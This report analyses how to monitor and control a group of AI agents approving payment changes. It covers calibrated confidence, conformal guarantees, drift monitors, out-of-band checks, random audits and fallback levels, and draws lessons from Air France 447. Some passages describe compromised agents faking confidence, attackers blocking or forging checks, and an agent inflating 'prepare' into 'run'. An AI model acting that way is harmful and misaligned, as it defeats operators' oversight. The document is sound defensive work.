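The last agent ranks changes just as well as the agent above it does, but overstates its confidence in the doubtful ones. Past results are enough to correct this by relabelling its "90%" as "54%". No relabelling would improve the first agent's reports. An operator may still misread "54%", which is a separate problem.

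### Training agents to state useful probabilities

In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained agents to produce such probabilities and to use each other's. In their method, MASCAL, an agent first answers and then writes a short analysis of how reliable its answer is. The system calculates confidence from the relative probabilities the model assigns to two designated symbols, one for high confidence and one for low, instead of having the model write out a number.

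The researchers train the first agent with one reward for right answers and another, based on the Brier score, for confidence close to the outcome. A further correction adjusts the probability itself. They then freeze the first agent and train a second one on its actual reports, including the wrong ones. During this training, they give more weight to the parts of the second agent's output that would change if the first agent's confidence were hidden.

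The agents all started from Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often the final answer was right. "Hidden" means that Fan and colleagues removed the first agent's confidence in the trained MASCAL system, and "random" means that they replaced it with random numbers.

| Arrangement | Trained without confidence | MASCAL | Hidden | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent searches and hands over to the next | 47.5% | 59.0% | 50.0% | 49.3% |
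| Two agents search and report to a third | 54.8% | 61.5% | 55.0% | 54.8% |
| One agent reviews another's logic answer | 73.9% | 76.6% | 76.3% | 73.9% |
| One agent reviews another's mathematics answer | 72.9% | 78.7% | 77.4% | 73.1% |

The review rows are closest to the payment group's work. In those rows, removing the confidence figure lowered scores only slightly, because the reviewer could judge the answer on its content, but replacing it with a random figure lowered them by up to 5.6 points. Fan and colleagues also found, in training, that a misleading figure was worse than none. When they left out the direct correction to the probability, the arrangement with two searching agents fell to 51.8%, below the version that passed on no confidence.

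The final confidence was most useful for deciding which answers to withhold. When the system delivered only the 20% of its answers with the highest confidence, 86–97% were right, depending on the task, compared with 59–79% of all answers. In the payment group, an equally strict filter would send four out of five changes to the operator, so it suits irreversible changes better than routine ones.

Rechecking helped much less. When the system sent the least confident 20% of answers back for another search, overall accuracy in the handover arrangement rose by 0.74 percentage points, a net gain of about 37 correct answers per thousand rechecked. Rechecking a random 20% slightly lowered accuracy. MASCAL's agents could identify doubtful answers but could rarely correct them using the same tools.

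Fan and colleagues also tried longer chains than those used in training. With three handovers, only 20.2% of answers were right. MASCAL's Brier score stayed low at 0.174, compared with 0.674 for agents trained without confidence, but it was no longer better than that of a constant estimate. Someone who knew only the overall success rate and always answered "20%" would have scored 0.161. MASCAL's confidence still ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76.

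All of these agents cooperate. The method does not prevent a compromised agent from reporting 0.99 confidence in a bad answer, and agents that have learned to act on each other's confidence may be easier to mislead that way.

### Following uncertainty through the group

A group's final answer also depends on who persuaded whom. Several methods therefore estimate confidence from the whole exchange of messages. *UMAS* (the name of both a method and its paper) does so without any extra model calls. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMAS*, start from the probability that a model assigned to the words of each response, which it computes anyway. When an agent revises its answer after reading others, its running confidence becomes a mixture:

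new confidence = (1 − w) × old confidence + w × confidence in the latest response

The weight w is larger if the other agents were more confident than this one. The group's score is the average over all agents and rounds. Across five benchmarks and two ways of organising the discussion, UMAS raised AUROC by about 10.5 points (on a scale of 100) over the best existing method in each setting. Well over half of the gain came from averaging over the whole discussion instead of scoring only the final answer. The score gives a ranking rather than a probability, and its designers call the weighting "not a truth detector". A confidently wrong agent increases w for every agent that reads its message.

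*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the share of agents that back the winning answer. This share can understate or overstate how likely the answer is to be right. Agents that are wrong may scatter over many answers, so an answer with 40% of the votes can be more reliable than it looks. Agents may also talk each other into the same mistake, in which case even 90% agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. The payment group has to worry mainly about these shared mistakes, because a vote to approve or reject has only one wrong answer.

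The CAGE-CAL method compares the discussion with a run in which the same agents answered the same question without communicating. It also uses records of which agents tend to fail together on similar questions. A trained model combines these inputs into a probability that the group is right. Calibration error fell from 18.0 points for the raw vote share to 5.6, and AUROC rose from 72.8 to 83.6. On communication patterns absent from the training data, calibration error was 6.6 points and AUROC was 82.2.

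Much simpler methods achieve part of this. Rescaling the vote share according to past results cut the calibration error to 7.0, but did not improve the ranking. The comparison with a silent run, which is the central idea of CAGE-CAL, added only 0.6 points of AUROC to a version that used only the discussion. A payment company with few labelled cases should probably start with rescaling, and keep the votes from before the discussion in case it wants to add the comparison later.

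*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) estimates each agent's risk of error in turn. An older method, PropUQ-MAS, treats errors as spreading from sender to receiver, so a riskier sender can never lower the receiver's estimated risk. But a receiver may notice a mistake and correct it, or reject a message that was right. Ganguly and colleagues' model uses each exchange to estimate two effects on the receiver's risk, one if the sender was right and one if it was wrong. It then weights the two effects according to the sender's estimated risk.

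Suppose an agent's own evidence suggests a 12% risk of error, and the exchange shows that it copied a conclusion sent by another agent. Copying might reduce the receiver's risk a little if the sender was right and raise it greatly if the sender was wrong. With plausible values for these two effects, the receiver's risk is 10% when the sender's risk is 20%, and 55% when the sender's risk is 80%.

The method improved AUROC by about 0.05 on average (on a scale from 0 to 1) in groups of four small models, though PropUQ-MAS did better in several tests with the largest of these models. The model needs the receiver's reply as input, so it works only after the receiver has replied. It could hold a change in the payment group's queue but could not stop an agent from being misled. All three methods also need access to the agents' real messages or word probabilities, which a compromised agent may be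 able to fake.

### What conformal prediction promises

Unlike these estimates, conformal prediction comes with a guarantee, and it works with any model. Suppose the company has 99 past changes for which it knows the right verdict. It records the probability the group gave to the right verdict on each change and takes the tenth lowest as a threshold, say 0.3. For a new change, it keeps every verdict with a probability of at least 0.3. If the group gives 0.8 to "approve" and 0.2 to "reject", only "approve" remains and the system can act. If it gives 0.6 and 0.4, both remain and the change goes to the operator. At least 90% of the sets of verdicts kept this way will contain the right one.

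The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the statistics. It does not require the agents to be independent. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) explains that dependence among several answers to one question makes the sets larger but leaves the guarantee intact. The guarantee therefore still holds for seven agents that share their errors, as long as they share them in the same way on new changes as on old ones.

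Discussion can break that condition. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated models that answered alone, then showed them messages from other agents that all backed the same wrong answer. The sets should have contained the right answer 90% of the time but did so only 74% of the time, because the messages changed how the models responded to the questions. The drop was much larger on questions where the models had been unsure. In some cases a wrong answer became the only one left in the set, so a system that escalates doubtful cases would have acted on it. When the other agents were right or divided, the guarantee held. The remedy is again to use votes from before the discussion, or at least to calibrate under the same conditions as in live use.

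The guarantee, even when it holds, is an average. If one change in twenty is irreversible, a system can miss the right verdict on every irreversible change and still meet a 90% guarantee. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to debates between agents, notes this limit and a less obvious one. Its guarantee holds for any round of debate, but only if the designer picks the round in advance. It doesn't apply to a system that stops as soon as only one answer remains, because the stopping round then depends on the data.

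Conformal guarantees also cover only single predictions, as Li points out in the work on chains of agents, while a task may need twenty correct steps in a row. If each step has a 1% failure rate, adding up the rates, as for the three layers of checks, gives at least an 80% chance that all twenty are right. To promise 95% for the whole task, the company needs a 99.75% guarantee for each step, and conformal prediction needs at least 399 labelled examples per step to set a threshold that strict.

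Multiplying the confidence agents report at each step does not reliably give the probability that the whole task succeeds, even if each report is well calibrated. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that reports 50% confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two figures gives 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails. In their experiments, on tasks of up to 50 steps, agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

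### Noticing when calibration has drifted

Calibration is measured on past cases, so it may not hold when conditions change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists what can change after deployment, including the requests, the users, the documents that agents retrieve, their tools and the model itself. Even a change that leaves the agents as capable as before can make their reported confidence inaccurate. Suppose a payment agent is calibrated while 90% of proposed changes are good, and then a careless supplier starts submitting changes and the share falls to 70%. If the agent keeps weighing evidence the same way, the changes it rates 95% likely to be good will be good only about 83% of the time.

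Testing agents' calibration regularly makes a false alarm more likely over time. If nothing has changed and each day's result is independent, a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a better than even chance of raising a false alarm within two weeks. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes an "anytime-valid" monitor, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, such as 5%, however long it runs.

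The monitor works like a gambler who bets that something has changed. It compares each new outcome with the agent's forecast and ranks the result among all earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so no betting strategy can be expected to make money. The gambler starts with one euro and bets on the ranks that have come up most often so far. The monitor raises the alarm if the euro grows to twenty, because the chance of that ever happening in a fair game is at most one in twenty. Since nobody knows when a change might begin, the gambler divides the euro among bets that start at different times.

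This guarantee covers only false alarms. The monitor detects changes in calibration, so an agent that has been overconfident from the start never triggers it. It may be slow to detect a change, especially one that affects only some kinds of case, and a long history without changes can delay it further. If it misses a change for long enough, the new behaviour starts to look normal and the evidence of a change weakens. Farran tested it on artificial data with a forecasting model, not with language-model agents.

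Delayed detection can matter more than false alarms. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests a monitor that supplements scarce human labels with another model's judgments. In a question-answering task that gradually became harder, the error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, and an older method did so at about step 530. With the monitor's delay of about 220 steps, a payment group that decides on 20 changes a day would have worked beyond its limit for 11 days. No practical holding queue is that long, so a drift monitor can protect later changes but not the ones it needs to detect the problem.

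Farran's guarantee also assumes that, while nothing changes, outcomes are independent and follow one pattern. But payment changes often arrive in related batches. If one faulty software library leads to ten bad changes in an afternoon, the monitor may count that one fault as ten independent failures. The company could count each batch as one observation, which would make false alarms less likely but detection even slower. The company also learns outcomes mainly for the changes it approves, so to check the confidence behind rejections, it has to run a random sample of rejected changes on a copy of the system.

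*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* suggests that old calibration guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt once the alarm sounds. For the payment group, this means dropping to an assurance level that doesn't use confidence figures until there are enough new cases. A hundred outcomes at a stated confidence of 90% are enough to estimate the true accuracy only to within about six percentage points either way. If the group handles 20 changes a day and perhaps a quarter of them are reported near that confidence, collecting a hundred outcomes would take about 20 days.

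## When should a decision be checked outside the group?

Votes and confidence figures both come from the agents, so both can miss a mistake that all seven make confidently. An out-of-band check verifies a decision through a channel or source of evidence that the agents being checked do not control. The idea is much older than AI agents, and its history shows which details matter.

### Calling back on a known number

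In a common fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier by email and asks a company to send its next payment to a new account. JPMorgan cites FBI figures showing that this kind of email fraud caused over $2.77 billion in losses in 2024. It recommends a callback, in which the company confirms the request using contact details it already has. Its earlier advice was not to use a phone number from the email, because the criminal may answer. The FBI also recommends verifying changes to account information through a secondary channel.

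A callback works because someone who has taken over a supplier's email does not usually control the supplier's phone. Recognising the voice adds less assurance than it used to. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) describes how AI is learning to imitate customers' voices, faces and behaviour.

Login codes sent to a phone apply the same principle. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets rules for them in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* require the code to travel over a channel separate from the one used to log in, and the code must not be sent by email. Both channels may end on the same device, as long as the device does not leak information between them.

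The current version also withdraws a method in which the user compared codes shown on two channels and approved the login if they matched. Attackers sent so many requests that some people approved one just to make the requests stop. Users now have to transfer the code from one channel to the other, for example by typing it.

People can also compare codes to confirm that two machines hold the same file. Suppose the operator approves a change on a laptop, and the release server receives it over a network that an attacker controls. Both machines could display a code calculated from the file. A 15-bit code has only 32,768 possible values, so the attacker could try variations of a malicious file until one produced the right code. A 160-bit code would prevent this, but someone would have to read out 16 short English words.

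*Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings* (Vaudenay, 2005) showed that a 15-bit code can be enough. The laptop sends the file with a commitment, which fixes a random number while keeping it hidden. The server replies with its own random number, the laptop reveals its number, and the code combines the two. An attacker has to choose the forged file before learning which code it must match, so each attempt has about a 1 in 32,768 chance of succeeding.

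Vaudenay's method assumes that an attacker can delay, delete or replay the short code sent between the machines, but cannot forge or alter it. A missing confirmation must therefore never count as approval. The method also assumes that someone compares the codes, which NIST's experience gives reason to doubt. The operator should therefore type the laptop's code into the server.

### Separate control and separate causes of error

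An outside check protects against lying agents only if they cannot choose, alter or suppress its result. It protects against honest mistakes only if it tends to fail on different changes than the agents do. Many checks have one of these properties without the other. If another company runs the same model on the agents' summary of a migration, the agents cannot change that model's verdict, but it may well repeat their mistake about yen. Comparing account totals would expose that mistake, but it would not protect against a lying agent that can edit the totals.

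*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) measured how easily a checker inherits the errors of those it checks. Six agents handled an order in a simulated supply chain, and each filed a report. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps and asked an auditor, a different language model, to identify that step. In one set of runs, no agent named the right step in 59.5% of cases. When the auditor worked from the reports in those cases, it found the right step only 4.1% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. With the original documents, it succeeded 60.3% of the time.

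Most of the damage came from one clause in each report, in which the agent said where it thought the fault began. Deleting that clause raised the auditor's accuracy from 4.1% to 45.2% when the agent had named the wrong step, but lowered it from 70.5% to 55.7% when the agent had named the right one. By these figures, deleting the clause improves overall accuracy if agents misidentify the origin in more than about a quarter of cases. The payment company could avoid the trade-off by having the checker record a verdict from the original material before reading the agents' conclusions.

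A different type of model can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 84 confident errors by Jev, a judge that returns probabilities and writes no text. Ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

An auditor that reads the agents' own reasoning can still help when they disagree. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that finds where the agents' arguments diverge and compares the evidence for each branch. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the auditor recovered the right answer 65% of the time on a set of school mathematics problems and 82% of the time on a set of competition problems. But the method needs at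 least one agent to have reasoned correctly, so it offers little help with unanimous mistakes, which are the main reason to look outside the group.

### What each kind of check can establish

| Check | What a pass can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test in a clean environment | The change works on the cases tested | Other cases, live conditions |
| Machine-checked proof | A stated property holds for every input covered | Whether it is the right property |
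| Independent ledger or sensor | What actually happened | Why it happened, and what will happen next |
| Signed record of authority | Which key approved which exact instruction | Whether the signer was deceived or the key stolen |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a machine loaded | Whether the software is correct |
| Confirmation by a person | That the person wants the change | Whether the change does what the person expects |

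A clean environment is a freshly built copy of the system that the agents cannot modify. The company could run the migration there on yesterday's payments and compare the results with correct amounts supplied by someone other than the agents. This would expose the yen mistake if yesterday's payments included one in yen. The agents could not reliably supply the amounts themselves, because if they believe yen have cents, they would write tests with the wrong expected amounts.

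A proof covers cases that nobody thought to test. The program that checks it can be small and conventional, so it doesn't matter whether an unreliable model wrote the proof. However, somebody still has to state the right requirement, as with the policy gate in *LEANGUARD*. The company could prove that the software multiplies every amount by 100 before sending it to the bank, and the proof would be valid even though amounts in yen shouldn't be multiplied.

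A ledger held by the company's bank records what customers were actually charged. It is probably the best way to detect the yen mistake, because people can use it without a theory of what went wrong. The evidence arrives only after some payments have gone through, so this check works best with a gradual release. The bank must keep the ledger from its own records, since a report compiled from the payment system's data would repeat that system's errors. Outside evidence is useless if people dismiss it, as FirstEnergy's operators did with their neighbours' telephone calls in 2003.

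Signed records matter most when instructions pass through several agents. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems in *SoK*, and warn that an instruction can lose its origin, purpose and authority when agents summarize, translate or delegate it, even when each exchange is valid. An agent might turn "prepare the migration for review" into "run the migration". The release server should therefore check the operator's original signed instruction, including its scope and expiry date, instead of the last agent's account of it.

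With hardware attestation, a protected part of the processor signs a record of the software the machine loaded. The company can use this record to confirm that an agent runs the approved model and system prompt, if it covers both. The record does not show what the agent read afterwards, so an approved agent misled by a malicious document would still pass. Attestation is also only as reliable as the hardware.

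Only a person can confirm what the company wants. For example, no test or proof can establish whether the daily transfer limit was supposed to fall to €200, so the operator has to confirm it. But if the operator sees only the agents' description of a migration, they also need evidence from one of the other checks that the description matches the actual change.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a change approved by the group has a 2% chance of being wrong. An outside check catches 90% of wrong changes and passes 95% of sound ones. By Bayes' rule, a change that passes the check has about a 0.2% chance of being wrong.

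(0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0021

The risk falls from 2% to about 0.2%. If the check shares the agents' blind spot and catches only 30% of the wrong changes they approve, the risk falls only to about 1.5%.

(0.02 × 0.7) / (0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0148

An outside check can catch most bad changes in a test but miss most of those that the group wrongly approves. Suppose a company tests a check on 100 bad changes, of which its agents reject 90. The check catches 87 of those 90, but only 3 of the 10 that the agents approve. Its overall detection rate is 90%, but in use it receives only the changes that the agents approve, and it catches 30% of the bad ones. The company should therefore measure the check on bad changes that the agents have wrongly approved.

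The same calculation can include weak control of the channel. If a quarter of wrong changes come from an attacker who can also make the check report a pass, a check that would otherwise catch 90% of wrong changes catches only 67.5%.

| Check | Wrong changes caught | Risk after a pass | Chance the change is wrong after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate channel and separate errors | 90% | 0.21% | 27% |
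| Attacker controls the result for a quarter of wrong changes | 67.5% | 0.69% | 22% |
| Shares the agents' blind spot | 30% | 1.48% | 11% |

Nearly three quarters of the changes that fail even the best of these checks are sound, because sound changes are much more common than unsound ones. A failure should lead to an investigation, not automatic rejection, and each investigation takes the operator's time.

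A second check of the same quality would reduce the risk to about 0.02%, but only if it misses errors independently of the first. If it misses exactly the same errors, the risk stays at about 0.2% no matter how many such checks the decision passes.

### When a check is worth its cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple rule for when an agent should hand a decision to a person. It should do so when its confidence is below this threshold:

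threshold = 1 − (cost of escalating / cost of an error)

If the operator's time costs €50 and a wrong change costs €5,000, the threshold is 99%. The rule assumes that the agent's confidence is calibrated and that escalating prevents the error. For an imperfect check, the company can compare the loss it expects to prevent with the full cost of checking:

chance of error × share caught × loss > cost of check and delay + expected cost of false alarms

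Suppose the check costs €40 and each false alarm costs €200 to investigate. With the 2% error rate from before, a false alarm occurs on 4.9% of changes, so checking a change costs about €50 on average. A check that catches 90% of errors is worthwhile if a wrong change would cost more than about €2,800, but if it catches only 30%, the threshold rises to about €8,300.

An otherwise worthwhile check may not justify the delay it causes. If an urgent repair would stop a theft of €1,000 a minute, a 20-minute check costs an extra €20,000. The check is then worth waiting for only if a wrong repair would cost more than about €1.1 million. Otherwise, if the repair is reversible, the operator should release it and check it immediately afterwards. Starting checks before the vote finishes also saves time. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a model can similarly escalate partway through an answer,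 as soon as its progress suggests it will fail.

Agents should not rely on their default tendencies to decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. Some models tended to act unless that accuracy fell below about 54%, while others tended to escalate even when it was above 90%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its tendency. Models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

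After one small model was trained to work through the costs explicitly, its decisions were close to perfect when it was given an accuracy figure. Without that figure, it made one up, and only about 84% of its decisions were right. A short conventional program can compare a probability with a threshold more reliably. The payment company should therefore set the costs itself, have software outside the group make the comparison, and check every irreversible change regardless of the agents' confidence.

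### Escalation with a guarantee

The threshold still depends on whether confidence is accurate. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose it from labelled examples in a way that comes with a guarantee. They studied language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. For the payment group, the method would work as follows:

1. The company collects past changes with verdicts from human reviewers, and records the group's confidence in its own verdict on each.
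2. It starts with a very high threshold and counts how often the group disagreed with the reviewers on changes above it.
3. From that count, it calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate.
4. It lowers the threshold step by step, and keeps the last value before the upper limit exceeds the permitted rate.

The group then acts on new changes above the threshold and escalates the rest. This guarantee covers the decisions that the system accepts, whereas the conformal guarantee described earlier averages over all cases. If the company permits a 5% disagreement rate and wants 90% certainty that the threshold meets it, the company needs at least 45 past changes above the threshold with no disagreements, or 77 with one.

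The upper limit in step 3 makes a large difference. Jung and colleagues repeated one experiment 1,000 times, aiming for 90% agreement with people. When they relied on the measured disagreement rate alone, GPT-4-turbo met the target in 47.5% of runs. Their method, which tried cheaper models first and passed uncertain cases to stronger ones, met it in 90.8%, as designed. It accepted 55.7% of cases, two percentage points fewer than the first approach, and the rest would need a person.

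The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. It held when Jung and colleagues tested it on texts from models absent from the labelled examples, but that is a milder change than an attacker searching for weaknesses would cause. The guarantee is also only of agreement with human reviewers, so it does not rule out mistakes they share with the agents.

More recent work supports escalation mainly as a way to save money. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, used Jev's judgments when its confidence was high and passed other cases to GPT-6. With thresholds fixed in advance, this was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on 1,610 comparisons, at 41% of the cost. On two new and harder kinds of task, the system had the same accuracy as GPT-6 but escalated 74% of cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that similar arrangements beat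 the best single judge by at most 2.7 points when the fallback was a fast, inexpensive model. Large gains in accuracy require a fallback that is right where the first judge is wrong, so the designer still has to find judges whose errors have separate causes.

Raising the threshold quickly reduces the share of decisions an agent can make by itself. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), raising it from 0.5 to 0.95 cut that share from 69% to 44%. At 0.5, 250 of the agent's 251 decisions were already valid, so a higher threshold could do little to improve validity.

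### Confident errors and random audits

A system that checks only low-confidence decisions misses every error made with high confidence. In tests by Li, Miao and colleagues, 25–41% of GPT-6's errors in comparing two answers came with at least 90% confidence, as did 12–21% of Jev's. Suppose the payment group approves 1,000 changes, 20 of them wrong, and is as confident in its errors as GPT-6 was. If only changes approved with less than 90% confidence were checked outside the group, five to eight of the wrong ones would go unchecked. An outside check that catches 90% of the errors it sees would miss one or two more. The same check applied to all 1,000 changes would miss two in total.

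A model can remain confident even when the evidence conflicts. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined 3,514 wrong answers for which the evidence in the record was contradictory or irrelevant. The models gave 98.2% of these answers a probability of at least 80%. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that an on-device model's confident errors looked just like its confident correct answers. Asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers did provide a warning, but this method cannot reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

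Random audits can catch confident errors because they select decisions regardless of confidence. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) describes a labelled audit that found an unexpected group of answers with an average confidence of about 92% and an accuracy of about 1%. Almost all were 1,024 tokens (word fragments) long, which suggests that the software had cut them off before they finished. After this discovery, a simple rule about length could identify such answers without any labels.

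Audits would be slow to reveal errors in the payment group's decisions. If the group approves 20 changes a day with high confidence and audits a random 10%, or two a day, and 2% of the changes are wrong, an audit that catches 90% of errors would find the first wrong one after 28 days on average. Even if the audit caught every error, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of the changes are wrong would take about 150 audits without an error, or 75 days.

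Like drift monitors, audits therefore mainly protect later changes. They also provide an estimate of how many errors the threshold misses, since each error found in a random 10% sample represents about ten overall. Software outside the group should select the changes to audit after the vote, so that agents cannot predict which ones will be checked. An attacker who needs only one bad change to succeed still has a 90% chance of avoiding the audit, which is another reason to check every irreversible change.

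### When the outside channel is lost

If the outside check stops working, the group must drop to the highest assurance level whose guarantee does not depend on it. Which level that is depends on what the company has lost. In the example above, losing the check raises the risk per approved change from 0.2% to 2%, even if the agents work as before.

| Lost channel | Highest level still justified | Reason |
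| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean test environment | Changes the operator can reverse | The bank's ledger can still reveal a mistake in time to reverse it |
| Bank's ledger | Emergency repairs the operator signs | Nobody outside the group would notice a bad change |
| Connection to the operator | No changes; yesterday's configuration stays in place | Nobody can sign repairs or reverse mistakes |

Bensalem and colleagues suggest a finer adjustment based on an agent's level of autonomy, meaning the actions it may take and how long it may work before the next checkpoint. When operating conditions get worse, the system may only tighten these limits, and if the conditions are no longer valid, it restricts the plan or hands control to a person. After losing the test environment, for example, the payment group might release one reversible change at a time and wait for the ledger to confirm it. The system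 can't hand control to a person if it has lost its channel to the operator, so the company needs a second route that does not depend on the same network or login service.

An attacker who cannot forge a confirmation may still be able to block it. If the group continued at the top level without the check, blocking it would help the attacker as much as forging a pass. If the group stopped everything whenever any check failed, the attacker could halt all changes by blocking one check. Falling back to an intermediate level limits both dangers.

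The system also has to detect the loss. A signed test message every minute would reveal a broken connection, but a faulty check that approves everything would still reply on time. The company should also send the check known bad changes at random times and confirm that it rejects them. Each approval should name the exact change and expire soon, so that an attacker cannot reuse an old one. For logins, NIST guidelines allow a code to be used only once and within ten minutes.

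When the channel returns, the company should check the changes that the group released without it before restoring the top level.

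## Can operators understand a falling guarantee and act on it?

If the payment group loses its outside check, software can block the riskier changes automatically. But only the operator can sign an emergency repair or decide to wait out a stall, and those decisions depend on knowing what the group no longer guarantees. The flight computers in many Airbus aircraft have given pilots similarly graded guarantees for decades.

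### Airbus control laws

On an Airbus A330, the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail according to rules that Airbus calls control laws. Under normal law, the computers keep the aircraft within safe limits, called protections, whatever the pilot commands. One protection limits the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

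When sensors or computers fail, the aircraft switches to a flight control law with fewer protections. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes the steps.

| Control law | Protections | Moving the stick sideways |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Pitch and bank angle, load on the structure, high speed, angle of attack | Sets how fast the aircraft rolls |
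| Alternate 1 | Load on the structure, and some of the others in full or weaker form | Sets how fast the aircraft rolls |
| Alternate 2 | Load on the structure, and sometimes weaker protection against extreme speeds | Moves the control surfaces directly |
| Direct | None | Moves the control surfaces directly |

Under normal law, the computers prevent the aircraft from stalling even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Under alternate and direct law, the guarantee weakens to a warning before a stall, given by a recorded voice that repeats "stall", and the pilots must prevent the stall themselves.

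The A330's computers choose the control law partly by a vote among three airspeed measurements. They normally use the middle value and reject any value that strays too far from the other two. If the remaining two then disagree, the computers reject both and switch to alternate 2. The vote handles one bad sensor well, but ice can block several speed probes at once, a common-cause error. A separate monitor therefore switches to alternate 2 if the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

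### What the crew of Air France 447 saw and heard

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board when ice crystals probably blocked its speed probes. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode called alternate 2. The captain was resting, so two copilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

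The computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but the crew received no message about it. The central warning display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the switch to alternate law. It also showed "PROT LOST", although the aircraft still had its protection against excessive structural loads, and it did not show which version of alternate law applied. Another line gave a maximum speed but no minimum, so the crew may have thought the main danger was flying too fast. New messages kept displacing old ones while the crew tried to read the display.

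Within about ten seconds, both copilots had said that the speed readings were wrong. The one not flying then read out the change to alternate law. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The BEA considers it possible that the pilot flying didn't understand what alternate law implied and still believed that the aircraft could not stall. He may have feared excessive speed instead, since he reduced thrust and tried to extend the speed brakes. The investigators present these as inferences from the pilots' words and actions.

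Several other signals made the right diagnosis harder. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the main stall warning. Guidance bars disappeared from the pilots' screens and then came back, and their return made them look trustworthy, but at times they directed the pilot to raise the nose. The stall warning also had a design flaw. When all the measured speeds were below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. Lowering the nose, which was the right action, could therefore start the warning again. At least twice, the pilot responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

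Alternate 2 also felt much like normal law when the pilot moved the stick forwards or back. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot approaching a stall usually has to pull the stick back, and feels it, but an A330 in alternate law could slow down and stall without the pilot moving the stick.

The captain returned after about a minute and a half. The aircraft was falling fast but was still close to its cruising altitude, and the copilots could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. He had not seen what led to this, and he never identified the stall.

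Other crews had also struggled when they lost their speed readings. In the seventeen similar events that the BEA compared, crews rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had known about the icing but considered the risk under control, partly because the procedure existed. A payment company could make the same mistake by assuming that somebody will follow a procedure because it has written one for each assurance level.

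The payment group's dashboard could easily repeat the display's main fault. If the bank's ledger goes offline, the operator might see "confirmation unavailable", "release delayed", "assurance reduced" and "audit incomplete" within a few seconds. One message naming the ledger as the cause would be far more useful. The dashboard must also distinguish "no problem found" from "no data", or it may stop alerting the operator when the situation is at its worst, as the stall warning did.

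### Acting on the wrong level

A pilot who believes an aircraft is still in normal law after it has switched to another law is experiencing mode confusion. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of a book on human error, defines a mode error as an action that would be right in one configuration but is taken while the device is in another. This happens only when the person has lost track of the configuration and the machine responds to the same input differently in each one.

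Suppose the payment dashboard has a "Release" button. At the top assurance level, the button sends a change to the seven agents for a vote, but at the emergency level it signs the change and puts it live immediately. An operator who hasn't noticed the drop in level may press it on a half-checked repair, expecting the agents to catch any mistakes. The designers can remove this ambiguity by using two buttons with different names and labeling the emergency one to show that no further review will take place.

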